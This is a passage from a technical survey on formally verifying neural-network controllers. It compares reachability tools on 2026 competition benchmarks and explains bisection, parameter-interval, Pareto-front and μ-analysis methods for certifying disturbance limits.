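If the enclosure overlaps the unsafe set, a tool can split the starting set, as in the two-neuron loop, and run a query for each piece. Smaller pieces also shrink the error intervals of Taylor models.

To prove that a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, reaches its target height and stays there, CROWN-Reach cut the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 3,466 seconds. CORA proved the same property in 33 seconds. For a double pendulum, JuliaReach used 72 pieces and took 825 seconds, while CROWN-Reach used 225 pieces and took 67 seconds, so the number of pieces alone does not predict the running time.

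Several methods reduce the computation. α,β-CROWN splits only the pieces that remain undecided, and Li and colleagues report that it can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. The 2023 interval method tested on the disturbed vehicle cuts the set again at every step, but computes network bounds only once for each group of small pieces. Finer cuts can still add considerable computing time. When Jafarpour and colleagues used them on a double integrator, the area of the final set fell from 0.062 to 0.0099, but the time rose from 0.10 to 1.76 seconds.

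The controller's training also affects how much computation the proof takes. Sasaki and colleagues include two networks that steer a robot around an obstacle, one with standard training and one trained on whole sets of states. CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting to prove the standard network safe, but only 2.3 seconds for the set-trained one. CROWN-Reach used 640 pieces for the standard network and 25 for the set-trained one.

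Splitting is much less useful against a changing disturbance. A starting state or an unknown constant has one value per run, so splitting its range into ten pieces means ten queries. A disturbance can take a new value at every step, so halving its range at each of 50 steps would give about 10¹⁵ combinations. Splitting the starting set further also does little to narrow the enclosure when ε is large, because even a single starting point then leads to a wide one.

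### The possible answers

A query can end with a proof, a violation, an unknown result or a time-out. A proof raises the certified limit to the query's disturbance size ε, unless an earlier query has already certified a larger one.

A violation puts an upper bound on the true limit. CORA first simulates random runs. If one is unsafe, CORA encloses that run with set-based methods, because an ordinary simulation contains numerical errors. JuliaReach does the same for the run from a single starting point that its users choose. For an airplane model, they chose the highest starting value of every variable, and the run left the safe region within seven control periods.

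The result is unknown when the enclosure overlaps the unsafe set but the tool has found no unsafe run. CORA returned "unknown" for one double-pendulum controller that CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both proved safe. For a spacecraft docking problem, CORA's simulated runs looked stable, but the enclosure it computed grew uncontrollably.

A time-out means the tool was still splitting or refining when it reached its time limit, which is 30 seconds in one example by Li and colleagues. With more time, the same query might end in a proof or a violation. Neither an unknown result nor a time-out changes the certified limit or the smallest breaking disturbance, so the gap between them stays the same.

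### The tools in 2026

The competition is part of a workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems (ARCH). The 2026 competition included the four tools described above and 12 benchmarks. The previous year's report, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, lists the same benchmarks and a fifth tool, NNV. Sasaki and colleagues found that the four returning tools gave essentially the same answers as the year before. The main improvement was in speed, with JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum falling from 40 minutes to 14.

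The table gives the 2026 results, with times in seconds for proofs and violations. A dash means the tool has no result for the problem.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | proved, 3.2 | proved, 2.9 | proved, 0.12 | proved, 0.49 |
| Unicycle | proved, 8.0 | proved, 10.5 | – | proved, 7.1 |
| Cart with rotating weight, ReLU network | proved, 9.0 | proved, 2.9 | – | proved, 66 |
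| Single pendulum | proved, 4.1 | proved, 0.65 | violated, 0.03 | proved, 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | unknown | proved, 67 | – | proved, 825 |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" | violated, 5.6 | violated, 1.2 | – | violated, 0.39 |
| Airplane | violated, 6.8 | violated, 6.1 | – | violated, 1.9 |
| Attitude control | proved, 5.2 | proved, 3.2 | inconsistent | proved, 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | proved, 33 | proved, 3,466 | – | unknown |
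| Spacecraft docking | unknown | – | – | unknown |
| Robot navigation, standard training | proved, 412 | proved, 135 | – | not proved |
| Robot navigation, set-based training | proved, 2.3 | proved, 22 | proved, 33 | proved, 7.6 |
| Cart and pole | proved for a smaller starting set, 227 | unknown | – | – |

The twelfth benchmark, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, has several variants. The cart with the rotating weight has two more controllers, which all four tools proved correct.

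The "more robust" pendulum controller fails while the "less robust" one passes because they have different requirements. The first must keep all four variables within ±1.5 for 0.4 seconds, and the second must keep them between −1.7 and 2 for a full second.

A tool's answer applies only to the closed loop it models, as the single pendulum shows. immrax models the network as updating its command continuously, while the other three tools hold each command for 0.05 seconds, as the benchmark requires. In immrax's model, the pendulum enters the safe region too late. For attitude control, the results table lists a violation for immrax, but the text describes a proof.

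These networks are small by current standards, with fewer than a thousand neurons and at most five hidden layers. The developers also tuned their tools for each problem; JuliaReach's error tolerance, for example, ranges from 10⁻⁹ to 0.5. Settings that work for one benchmark or one value of ε may therefore not work for another.

Only the unicycle, a simple four-variable model of a car, has an explicit disturbance, an error w between −0.0001 and 0.0001 in its acceleration. If the controller did not correct for it, a constant error of 0.0001 would change the speed by 0.001 over the ten-second run. The range of starting speeds is ten times as wide as that change, so the benchmark is a weak test of how well the tools handle disturbances. JuliaReach models w as an unknown constant, so its proof does not cover an error that changes during the run.

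The collision-avoidance benchmark has a different kind of uncertainty, the pilot's choice of acceleration. A set of networks advises the pilot to climb or descend, and often three accelerations comply with the advice. The pilot's aircraft must avoid the other one whatever the pilot chooses, but three choices at each of ten steps allow up to 59,049 sequences. Rather than check them all, the tools assume that the pilot either always takes the middle acceleration or always takes the one that brings the aircraft closer together.

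CORA and CROWN-Reach tested the middle and "worst" choices at four initial climb rates. They proved both choices safe at −19.5 and found violations for both at −25.5 and −28.5. At −22.5 the middle choice was safe but the "worst" choice was not, so the system fails the original requirement there. The original requirement remains unproved at −19.5 because the proofs cover only two ways of choosing.

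In the remaining benchmarks, only the starting state is uncertain. The masses, the friction and the lead car's braking are fixed.

None of the four tools reports a largest tolerated disturbance. The nearest equivalent is a smaller starting set on which a tool succeeded after failing on the full one. JuliaReach proved the quadrotor correct when each of its six uncertain starting values could vary by ±0.004 instead of ±0.4, and the docking spacecraft when the initial velocities could vary by ±0.14 instead of ±0.28. CORA's proof for the cart and pole covers starting ranges 40% as wide as the originals. Sasaki and colleagues do not state whether slightly larger sets would also have passed. To obtain a certified disturbance limit for one of these controllers, an analyst would have to add a disturbance to the model and repeat the query for different values of ε.

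## Bisection on the disturbance size

Bisection keeps the number of reachability queries small, because each answer halves the range of disturbance sizes still in question.

### The algorithm

The analyst fixes the closed loop, the starting set, the unsafe set, the horizon and the tool's settings. The analyst also chooses a time limit for each query and a tolerance τ, the interval width at which the search stops.

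1. Query size 0. If the tool cannot prove even the undisturbed loop safe, stop and change the settings. Otherwise set a = 0.
2. Choose an upper end b and query it. If the tool proves b safe, set a = b, double b and query again. Continue until a query fails or b exceeds any disturbance that could occur in practice.
3. Query the midpoint m = (a + b)/2. If the tool finds a proof, set a = m. Otherwise set b = m.
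4. Repeat step 3 until b − a is at most τ, then report a as the certified limit.

If the starting bracket has width W, its width after n midpoint queries is W/2ⁿ. Reaching a tolerance τ therefore takes log₂(W/τ) queries, rounded up. For a bracket of width 1, a tolerance of 0.01 takes seven queries and 0.001 takes ten.

The time each query takes matters more than the number of queries. At the speeds of the 2026 quadrotor proofs, seven queries would take almost seven hours with CROWN-Reach and about four minutes with CORA.

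An analyst who doesn't know the limit's order of magnitude can test √(ab) instead of the midpoint, once a is above zero. Each test then halves the bracket on a logarithmic scale. Starting from a = 0.0001 and b = 10, the analyst can find the limit to within 1% in eleven queries.

The algorithm treats a time-out as a failure and moves the upper end b down to m. This is always sound, because the lower end a rises only after a proof. But it discards every size above m, although the tool may only have needed more time. Bisection is prone to this because it converges on sizes where a proof barely succeeds, and those queries are often the slowest.

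### Keeping three numbers

The upper end b may be a size at which the tool found an unsafe run, or one at which it merely failed to find a proof. A better version of the algorithm separates these cases by recording the largest size proved (p), the smallest size at which the tool failed without finding an unsafe run (f), and the smallest size with a real counterexample (c).

| Result of the query at m | Update |
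|---|---|
| Proof | Raise p to m |
| Concrete unsafe run | Lower c to the largest disturbance in that run |
| Unknown or time-out | Lower f to m |

The value of c can be less than m. For example, if a query at size 0.8 returns an unsafe run whose disturbances never exceed 0.7, then 0.7 is a breaking size.

The next query is halfway between p and the smaller of f and c. When the search ends, the true limit ε* lies between p and c, and f does not bound it. If f is below c, the analyst has neither a proof nor a counterexample for the sizes between f and c. If the tool never failed below c, ε* is known to within τ. A program should stop with an error if p reaches c, since no size can be both safe and unsafe.

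The search for p does little to lower c. In the bisection on the two-neuron loop, p ended at 0.352 and f at 0.359. If the constant push had been the falsifier at each tested size, c would have stayed at 1, because that is the only tested size at which the push breaks the loop. Four more simulations, bisecting between 0.5 and 1, would lower c to 0.531. The falsifier is therefore worth running separately at sizes above f.

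### Two kinds of monotonicity

True safety is monotone: because the disturbance sets are nested, a loop that is safe at one size is safe at every smaller one.

Bisection relies on the stronger assumption that the tool succeeds at every size up to some point and fails at every size above it. This assumption holds if the tool's computation is inclusion monotone, meaning that enlarging the input set never removes points from the output set. The sets computed for a smaller ε then lie inside those for a larger ε at every step, so if the larger sets avoid the unsafe set, the smaller ones do too.

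Plain interval arithmetic is inclusion monotone. *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) notes that bounds for a composite function are also inclusion monotone if the bounds for its parts are. Such bounds need not be tight. Jafarpour and colleagues note that even when an embedding system uses the tightest possible interval bounds, its error can grow in proportion to the size of the uncertainty set.

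In *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Jafarpour and colleagues prove that the box computed by their embedding system contains the reachable set at all times. They offer three ways to bound the network's commands:

- The "global" version uses the command range over the whole box.
- The "hybrid" version computes bounding lines for the whole box but evaluates them on each face.
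- The "local" version computes new lines for each face.

For ReLU networks, they state that the local box lies inside the hybrid box, which lies inside the global one. Their proof assumes that CROWN's bounds for a smaller input box always lie inside its bounds for a larger one. They conclude from this that the embedding system is monotone, which would also make it inclusion monotone and so safe to use with bisection.

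The assumption is correct for plain interval bounds, which the paper treats as a special case of CROWN with all slopes set to zero. It is false for CROWN's usual rule for choosing the lower slope, and there is a counterexample with a single neuron. The proof that the box contains the reachable set does not use this assumption, so the error does not affect the safety guarantee.

### A counterexample with one neuron

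Suppose a ReLU's input y lies between −0.9 and 1. The upper end is larger in magnitude, so CROWN's rule sets the slope of the lower line to 1. That line is y itself, so the lower bound on the output is −0.9. If the input interval grows to between −1.1 and 1, the lower end is larger in magnitude, so the rule sets the slope to 0 and the lower bound rises to 0. The larger input interval therefore gives a smaller computed output range, 0 to 1 instead of −0.9 to 1. The true output range is 0 to 1 in both cases.

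A short loop shows how this misleads bisection. The state starts anywhere between 0 and 1, and a disturbance w between −ε and 0 is added to it, giving x(1) = x(0) + w. The neuron then sets the next state, x(2) = ReLU(x(1)). The loop is safe if x(1) is at least −1.2 and x(2) is at least −0.5. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so only the first condition can fail, and the true limit on ε is 1.2.

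For ε up to 1, the tool's lower bound on x(2) is −ε. For ε above 1, it is 0. The tool therefore gives these answers:

| Disturbance size | Lower bound on x(2) | Tool's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | −ε | proved |
| above 0.5, up to 1 | −ε | unknown |
| above 1, up to 1.2 | 0 | proved |
| above 1.2 | 0 | not proved, since x(1) can fall below −1.2 |

The result of bisection now depends on the starting bracket. With an upper end of 1.8, the first midpoint is 0.9, where the tool fails, and the search ends near 0.5. With an upper end of 2.2, the first midpoint is 1.1, where the tool succeeds, and the search ends near 1.2.

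The two-neuron loop behaved similarly: its certified limit fell when its starting set shrank.

Other settings that adapt to the problem can have the same effect. A tool with adaptive time steps may take longer steps for a smaller disturbance and so compute a looser enclosure. A tool that chooses where to split a set may happen to split it better for a larger disturbance. With a time limit, the answer can also depend on what else the computer is running.

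### Recovering the sizes that bisection misses

Any proof the tool finds is still valid. In the example, a proof at 1.1 also covers 0.9, where the tool failed. Bisection always reports a valid lower bound on ε*, but this may not be the largest size the tool can prove, because bisection never tries a larger size after a failure, such as the one at 0.9.

One remedy is to fix the slopes, the time step, the number of pieces and the order of splitting for the whole search. Limiting the number of splits instead of the running time also makes a query repeatable. Fixed settings make the answers more consistent but not necessarily better. In the one-neuron example, a fixed slope of 0 certifies the full 1.2, whereas a fixed slope of 1 certifies only 0.5.

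Another option is to scan upward from the result of bisection. Testing a bracket of width 1 in steps of 0.01 takes about 100 queries, compared with seven for bisection, so a coarse scan is usually more practical. The scan can stop at the smallest breaking disturbance, since no sound tool can prove that size or a larger one. In the example, testing 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1 would be enough to find the second range of provable sizes. Bisection between 1.1 and the breaking size would then raise the limit towards 1.2.

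The analyst can also retry a failed size with different slopes, more pieces or more time. One success is enough to certify the size, even if other settings failed. For example, with the interval method, the analyst could start with the hybrid version, which calls CROWN once per integration step, and use the local version only for sizes that fail, since it calls CROWN once per state variable at every step.

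### What such searches cost for classifiers

Researchers have run this kind of search on a large scale for image classifiers. In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues define a network's critical ε for an image as the largest size up to which no change to the image alters its classification. This is the classifier's counterpart of ε*. The queries are simpler than for a controller because the disturbance enters only once, at the input, and there is no plant.

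In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues searched for critical values of 12 networks that recognise handwritten digits. They tested disturbance sizes from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002, with a limit of one hour per query. Bisection over these 200 sizes should take at most eight queries per image, but it took an average of 12.68 and as many as 74, because some queries returned no answer. Across all their experiments on the training images, 3,432 of 107,495 queries timed out and another 6,205 ran out of memory.

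The program runs several queries at once to reduce the waiting time. With k queries, it divides the remaining range into k + 1 equal parts and tests the points between them. A proof at one size also holds for smaller sizes, and a counterexample also applies to larger ones, so the program can cancel any queries still running at those sizes.

| Queries at once | Average queries per image | CPU time per image (s) | Waiting time per image (s) |
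|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.68 | 10,162 | 9,781 |
| 2 | 11.78 | 12,750 | 6,717 |
| 4 | 18.33 | 19,582 | 5,574 |
| 8 | 28.51 | 27,234 | 4,433 |
| 16 | 22.46 | 15,657 | 5,878 |

Running eight queries at once cut the waiting time by more than half but used almost three times as much computation. Running sixteen was slower than running eight, which Bosman and colleagues attribute to each query having less memory. All five settings gave the same critical values.

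The verifier in this experiment was complete, so it always reaches a correct answer given enough time and memory. Its results can depart from the expected pattern only where it ran out of either and gave no answer. A reachability tool for closed loops can also return "unknown" after finishing its computation, so the classifier figures may underestimate the difficulty for controllers.

Bosman and colleagues also report the distance between the largest proved size and the smallest size with a counterexample, which they call the verification gap. For two of the digit networks with standard training, the gap averaged 0.002 to 0.003, about one step of their grid. For a convolutional network trained on deliberately perturbed images, it averaged 0.053, or about 26 steps. Almost 99% of the test images for that network had at least one unanswered query between the two bounds. In the harder experiments,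 most unanswered queries were for sizes close to the boundary between safe and unsafe disturbances.

More robust networks were often harder to verify. Training a digit network on perturbed images raised its critical values but also led to 59 to 69 times as many time-outs, depending on the training method. Training another network on whole sets of inputs made it easier to verify, with an average gap of 0.006, compared with 0.012 after standard training and 0.037 after training on individual perturbed images. The set-trained robot controller in the 2026 competition was also easier to verify.

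A classifier has a different critical value for every image, so comparing networks takes many searches. Kielhöfer and colleagues needed about 100 images to tell reliably which of two networks was more robust, and 200 if they made no assumption about how the values are distributed. At 10,162 seconds per image, 100 images take about 280 hours of CPU time per network. For a controller, one search can cover the whole starting set.

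### Solving for the disturbance size directly

Some methods treat ε as an unknown in an optimisation problem instead of testing one value after another. For classifiers, Bosman and colleagues mention two such verifiers, MIPVerify and MarabouOpt, which search directly for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Bosman and colleagues chose bisection because it works with any verifier.

For a linear system without a neural network, the disturbance limit can be computed directly, as in the earlier three-step example. At each step and for each condition, the undisturbed run's distance from a violation is divided by the factor by which the disturbances can add up. The limit is the smallest of these ratios.

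Saoud and colleagues write this calculation as a linear program, using Farkas' lemma to replace the requirement "for all disturbances" with a finite list of non-negative multipliers. The program minimizes 1/ε, so its minimum is the reciprocal of the resilience, although the printed theorem for reaching a target at a fixed time gives the minimum as the resilience itself.

*Maximally Resilient Controllers* uses the same lemma to choose a linear controller and ε together. The program is no longer linear because the controller's parameters and ε multiply other unknowns. For a mobile robot that has to visit two regions in turn, the solver found a controller that tolerates disturbances up to 0.0686. Such a solver may miss the best controller, but any solution that satisfies the constraints gives a controller that is guaranteed to tolerate disturbances up to that solution's ε.

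With a neural network in the loop, the bounding lines change with ε, unless they are computed once for the entire safe region. In the two-neuron loop, the lines for |x| ≤ 1 confine the network's output to −x/2 ± 0.25. The next radius is then r/2 + 0.25 + ε, and solving for ε gives a certified limit of 0.28 in a single calculation. Bisection with the same type of lines, recomputed for every set, certifies disturbances up to 0.354. The single calculation saves queries here, but its lines are looser than necessary in the early steps.

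For nonlinear systems, Saoud and colleagues use bounds on the derivatives to enclose the dynamics between two linear functions. As printed, their inequality is valid only for non-negative states. For example, if f(x) = 0.5x and the derivative bounds are 0 and 1, the lower bound at x = −1 is 0, which is above the true value of −0.5.

Their other method for nonlinear systems uses dReal, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution. For a given ε, dReal searches for disturbances no larger than ε that violate the specification. If it reports that none exist, that ε is safe. A reported solution may violate the specification only within a small numerical tolerance, so the analyst should simulate it before counting it as a counterexample. Saoud and colleagues find the limit by bisection on ε, using dReal to check each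 value. This method gave the higher of the two limits for the cruise-control example, but that problem has only two state variables and four steps. A neural network would add conditions for every neuron at every step.

### Optimising over sampled disturbances

Scenario optimisation replaces the infinite set of possible disturbances with a finite sample. *Maximally Resilient Controllers* draws M random disturbance sequences of size at most 1, multiplies them all by ε, and looks for the largest ε and the controller parameters for which every sampled run meets the specification. Finding a solution in its cruise-control example took about four seconds.

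| Sampled sequences | Largest ε found | Bound on the risk of violation, at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.039 | 85.1% |
| 100 | 0.0367 | 20.2% |
| 500 | 0.0305 | 4.6% |

The last row of *Maximally Resilient Controllers* means that, with 99% confidence, a new random sequence of size up to 0.0305 has at most a 4.6% chance of violating the specification. The confidence level allows for the chance that the original sample was unrepresentative. The 4.6% bound depends on how many of the sampled sequences affect the solution, here nine out of 500.

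This guarantee is only probabilistic, because nothing limits what happens between the samples. It also applies only to disturbances drawn from the same distribution, while a certified limit has to cover the worst sequence. In the two-neuron loop, random disturbances of up to 0.55 can exceed the true limit, but they cause violations so rarely that a sample of 500 sequences would almost certainly contain none.

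For a fixed controller, the largest ε that passes every sampled sequence is an upper bound on ε*, because ε* also passes them all. Just above this bound, at least one sampled sequence violates the specification, so the value belongs with the breaking disturbances rather than the certified limits.

Samples can support a non-probabilistic guarantee if they cover the whole set closely enough and the result cannot change too quickly between them. Das and colleagues use this approach for continuous-time systems. They place samples so that every point in the disturbance box is within δ of a sample, and calculate a bound L on how quickly the robustness can change. If the robustness is at least Lδ at every sample, it cannot be negative anywhere in the box. With L = 2 and δ = 0.01, for example, a robustness of 0.02 at every sample is enough. They use probability only to discuss how close the result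 is to the best possible bound.

However, each sample is a fixed point in the box and defines one bounding trajectory, while a real disturbance can change over time. The method can therefore miss violations of specifications that contain "or" or "eventually". For example, suppose a system starts at 0, its rate of change is −x + d, and it must satisfy either x ≥ −0.1 after one second or x ≤ 0.1 after two. A bounding trajectory never changes sign, so each one meets at least one condition and the method sets no limit on the disturbance. But a disturbance of −1 in the first second and +1 in the second takes the state to −0.63 and then to 0.40, which violates both conditions.

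The result also depends heavily on how tightly the trajectories are bounded. A coarser method replaces the entries of the system matrix with their absolute values, so it treats effects that die out over time as if they grew. For the DC motor's safety requirement, it therefore gave about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ instead of the disputed 0.2089.

Their extension to nonlinear systems linearises the dynamics around an equilibrium and subtracts the linearisation error from the tolerated disturbance. It requires twice continuously differentiable dynamics, which a closed loop with a ReLU controller generally does not have.

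## Parameter intervals and several uncertainties at once

Bisection on ε gives a single number. For a constant parameter, such as a vehicle's mass, a friction coefficient or a motor's gain, engineers usually want a certified interval around the nominal value used in the model, so they need both a lower and an upper limit. When several parameters are uncertain, a wider interval for one leaves less tolerance for the others.

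### Searching each end separately

The analyst first proves the loop safe at the nominal value p₀. One bisection then finds the largest t for which the tool proves safety from p₀ to p₀ + t, and another finds the largest s for which it proves safety from p₀ − s to p₀. The parameter is constant during each run, so its value lies in one of these two ranges, and the two proofs certify the interval from p₀ − s to p₀ + t.

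A search over symmetric ranges p₀ ± δ stops as soon as one side fails, even if the range could be extended further on the other side. The system is often more sensitive to changes in one direction than the other. With the same force, a vehicle 50% lighter than modelled has twice the modelled acceleration, while one 50% heavier has two thirds of it.

Each query has to cover a whole parameter range, because a loop that is safe at both ends may be unsafe in between. Suppose the state after one step is 4p(1 − p), where p is the parameter, and the state must not exceed 0.9. Both p = 0 and p = 1 give 0, but p = 0.5 gives 1.

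For some methods, checking the extreme parameter values is enough. *Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Gates, Newton and Gatsis, 2023) studies a platoon of nine vehicles over five steps. Two matrices describe how each vehicle moves, and each matrix may be up to 1% larger or smaller than its nominal value. The constraint that encloses the next states depends linearly on these matrices, so if it holds at all four combinations of their extremes, it also holds for everything between them. Ten independently varying entries would give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. The method computes a new box of states at every step, so its result also covers matrices that change during the run.

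### The small loop with an uncertain parameter

In the two-neuron loop, we can replace the disturbance with an uncertain parameter a, whose nominal value is 1:

x(k+1) = a x(k) + N(x(k))

As before, runs start with |x| ≤ 0.1 and must keep |x| ≤ 1 for four steps. Since N(x) = −x/2, each step multiplies the state by a − 0.5. The loop is therefore safe if 0.1 × |a − 0.5|⁴ is at most 1, so a must lie between −1.278 and 2.278. This range extends 2.278 below the nominal value but only 1.278 above it.

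Plain interval arithmetic uses only the largest magnitude of a in the range, A. The term ax lies between −Ar and Ar, and the network's output adds at most r/2, so the next radius is (A + 0.5)r. The proof succeeds if A is at most 1.278. For a symmetric range 1 ± δ, A is 1 + δ, so the largest certified δ is 0.278 and the range is 0.722 to 1.278. Searching for each end separately leaves the upper end at 1.278 but moves the lower end down to −1.278.

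The lower end is exact because, for negative a, the plant and the controller push the state in the same direction, so their effects add. For positive a, the controller counteracts the plant, but interval arithmetic still adds the two effects.

Splitting the range of a into narrow pieces also certifies −1.278 to 1.278. Certification fails for any piece above 1.278, however narrow, because splitting the range does not restore the lost relation between the state and the command.

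The linear relaxation with slope 1/2 keeps this relation and bounds the next state by (a − 0.5)x ± r/4. For a fixed a, the next radius is therefore (|a − 0.5| + 0.25)r.

| Analysis | Certified range of a |
|---|---|
| Plain intervals, symmetric range | 0.722 to 1.278 |
| Plain intervals, separate ends or narrow pieces | −1.278 to 1.278 |
| Linear relaxation with slope 1/2, separate ends | −1.028 to 2.028 |
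| Exact | −1.278 to 2.278 |

The relaxation gives a better upper limit for a, while plain intervals give a better lower limit. Because a is constant, the analyst can combine the two proofs to certify all values of a from −1.278 to 2.028.

### When proved pieces may be joined

Splitting the parameter range helps when its width causes the error. For the earlier loop x(k+1) = −x(k) + p, which must keep |x| ≤ 1 for ten steps, a tool that stores only ranges certifies p only up to a magnitude of 0.1, although the true limit for a constant p is 1.

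Suppose we cut the range of p into pieces of width 0.02. For a piece with centre c, the computed set is centred on c after odd steps and on 0 after even ones, and its radius grows by only 0.01 per step. After nine steps the set extends to c + 0.09, so the proof succeeds for centres up to 0.91. It succeeds for 92 pieces, which together cover every p between −0.92 and 0.92, more than nine times the range that a single query certifies.

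The joined range is valid only if p is constant. None of the 92 proofs covers a run in which p moves from one piece to another. For example, alternating p between 0.2 and −0.2 drives the state to a size of 2, although both values lie well inside the joined range.

For the same reason, an analyst cannot combine the results of two one-sided searches if the parameter may change during a run. A friction coefficient that depends on whether the road is wet may need a single query over its full range. In the two-neuron loop, it makes no difference whether the parameter a changes during a run, because each step multiplies the size of the state by at most 1.778 either way.

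### Sharing the tolerance between several parameters

Suppose the motor in the small loop delivers b times the command, with a nominal b of 1. The state is then multiplied by a − b/2 at every step. If a may differ from 1 by up to A and b by up to B, the loop is safe as long as

A + B/2 ≤ 1.278

A larger tolerance for one parameter leaves less for the other. The loop tolerates ±1.278 in a if b is known exactly, ±2.557 in b if a is known exactly, or ±0.852 in both. None of these boxes contains the others, so there is no single largest one. The pairs of tolerances (A, B) where neither can increase without reducing the other form a trade-off front, or Pareto front, which is a straight line here.

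One could choose the box with the largest area, which allows ±0.639 in a and ±1.278 in b, but this may leave too little tolerance for the parameter that is hardest to measure. The largest box may also change with how the analyst writes the model, for example in terms of 1/mass instead of mass.

In weighted scaling, the analyst chooses a deviation for each parameter based on its expected uncertainty, then multiplies all the deviations by the same number t. If a is likely to be within 0.1 of its nominal value and b within 0.4, the condition becomes 0.1t + 0.2t ≤ 1.278, so t can be as large as 4.26. The loop then tolerates about ±0.426 in a and ±1.70 in b. Bisection can find the largest t, and the number of queries it needs does not depend on the number of parameters.

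A MathWorks example uses a linear control loop with three parameters, each known to within 20%. MATLAB's *robstab* function computes that the loop remains stable until these ranges are scaled by a factor between 2.8830 and 2.8864, so all three parameters can be off by up to 57% at once. Different weights would give a different box for the same loop.

Shrinking a safe box keeps it safe, so an analyst can find the whole trade-off front without testing every pair of values. On a grid with 100 possible values of A and 100 of B, a simple search starts with the smallest A and the largest B, then increases A after each proof and reduces B after each failure. It reaches the edge of the grid after at most 199 queries, instead of the 10,000 needed to test every pair.

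*A 2-Dimensional Binary Search for Integer Pareto Frontiers* (Gafni, 2021) proves that the number of queries for an n by n grid must grow in proportion to n in the worst case. For example, if the front runs diagonally across the grid, each of the n pairs on the diagonal could be safe or unsafe regardless of the others, so each needs its own query. With k parameters, the number of such points is on the order of nᵏ⁻¹, so 100 values per parameter require roughly 10,000 queries for three parameters and a million for four. Searching the two ends of every interval separately doubles the number of quantities to trade off.

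Fronts with few corners need fewer queries. For k parameters with n values each, the algorithm in *Computing the Complete Pareto Front* (2015) uses p(k⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1) queries to find p corners, plus one for each corner on the unsafe side to confirm that it has missed nothing. With two parameters, 100 values each and five corners, it needs at most 81 queries. With 100 corners it would need about 1,600, far more than the simple search needs. The *ParetoLib* tool from Verimag, a research laboratory in Grenoble, extends binary search to any number of parameters and works with any external program that returns yes or no.

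As with bisection, a tool may certify one box but fail on a smaller one, so the computed front may lie below the best front the tool could certify.

### Dividing the parameter space into cells

A box around the nominal point can miss large safe areas. In the loop with a and b, the safe pairs form a diagonal band, because a stronger motor (larger b) compensates for a larger a. The loop is safe at a = 3 and b = 3 but unsafe at a = 3 and b = 1. Any box that contains both the nominal point and (3, 3) also contains (3, 1), so no safe box around the nominal point can include (3, 3).

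Paving can represent such a region by dividing the parameter space into cells. The tool marks a cell as safe if it proves that every parameter value in the cell is safe, and as unsafe if it proves that every value leads to an unsafe run. It splits the remaining cells and tries again. Marking a whole cell as unsafe requires a proof because an unsafe simulation only shows that the one parameter value it used is unsafe.

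For the small loop with a as its only parameter, paving the range from −4 to 4 with an exact analysis works as follows:

| Round | Cells queried | Safe | Unsafe | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 to 4 | – | – | −4 to 4 |
| 2 | two halves | – | – | −4 to 0, 0 to 4 |
| 3 | four quarters | 0 to 2 | −4 to −2 | −2 to 0, 2 to 4 |
| 4 | four cells of width 1 | −1 to 0 | 3 to 4 | −2 to −1, 2 to 3 |

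After 11 queries, a quarter of the range is undecided. Each further round takes four queries and halves the undecided part, so 20 more queries reduce it to less than 1% of the range.

Researchers use the same procedure for Markov models, which describe systems that move between states at random. In *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2019), the search stops when the decided cells cover a chosen percentage of the parameter space. It can also stop after any earlier round, and the decisions made by then remain correct. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) applies the idea to Markov decision processes, which also include a choice of actions. Its algorithm continues until the two kinds of decided boxes cover at least a fraction 1 − c of the parameter set, where the user chooses c.

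For Markov models, the undecided fraction can be made as small as desired, but only with an analysis whose error disappears as the cells shrink. Plain intervals would never give a proof for the small loop when a is between 1.278 and 2.278, however small the cells. To get one, the analyst would also have to split the states or use better bounds on the network.

The number of cells grows quickly with the number of parameters. With one parameter, the boundary is a few points, each in a single cell. With two, it is a line, and halving the cell width roughly doubles the number of undecided cells. With three, it is a surface, and the number quadruples. If a flat boundary crosses the middle of the space, leaving 1% of it undecided means about 100 undecided cells for two parameters, 10,000 for three and 10 billion for six. Paving is therefore practical for a few parameters, while weighted scaling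 remains practical for many.

### Two-sided bounds in robust control

For linear loops, control engineers have long computed both a limit on the uncertainty within which stability is guaranteed and a specific case that destabilizes the loop. They collect the uncertain parts of the loop in a matrix Δ and everything else in a matrix M, which depends on signal frequency. The structure of Δ shows which uncertainties are separate. For example, two independent parameters occupy the two diagonal entries, with zeros elsewhere. The loop reaches the edge of instability when det(I − MΔ) = 0 at some frequency.

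The structured singular value, written μ, is

μ(M) = 1 / min { σ̄(Δ) : det(I − MΔ) = 0 }

where the minimum is over all Δ with the required structure, and σ̄(Δ) is the largest singular value, the greatest factor by which Δ can lengthen a vector. If no such Δ makes the determinant zero, μ is 0. At a given frequency, 1/μ is the size of the smallest uncertainty that destabilises the loop. The smallest such value over all frequencies is the loop's stability margin.

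Young and Doyle (1990), in *Computation of μ with Real and Complex Uncertainties*, explain why engineers compute bounds on μ instead of its exact value. The margin is the reciprocal of μ, so an upper bound on μ gives a certified limit on how large the uncertainty may be. A lower bound comes with a specific uncertainty that breaks the system, and the reciprocal of the bound is the size of that uncertainty.

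For the matrix M with rows (0, 4) and (1, 0) and a diagonal Δ with entries δ₁ and δ₂, the determinant of I − MΔ is 1 − 4δ₁δ₂. It is zero when δ₁ = δ₂ = 0.5 and nonzero whenever both entries are smaller than 0.5 in magnitude, so μ is 2. The simplest upper bound on μ is the largest singular value σ̄(M), which is 4 and certifies uncertainties only up to 0.25.

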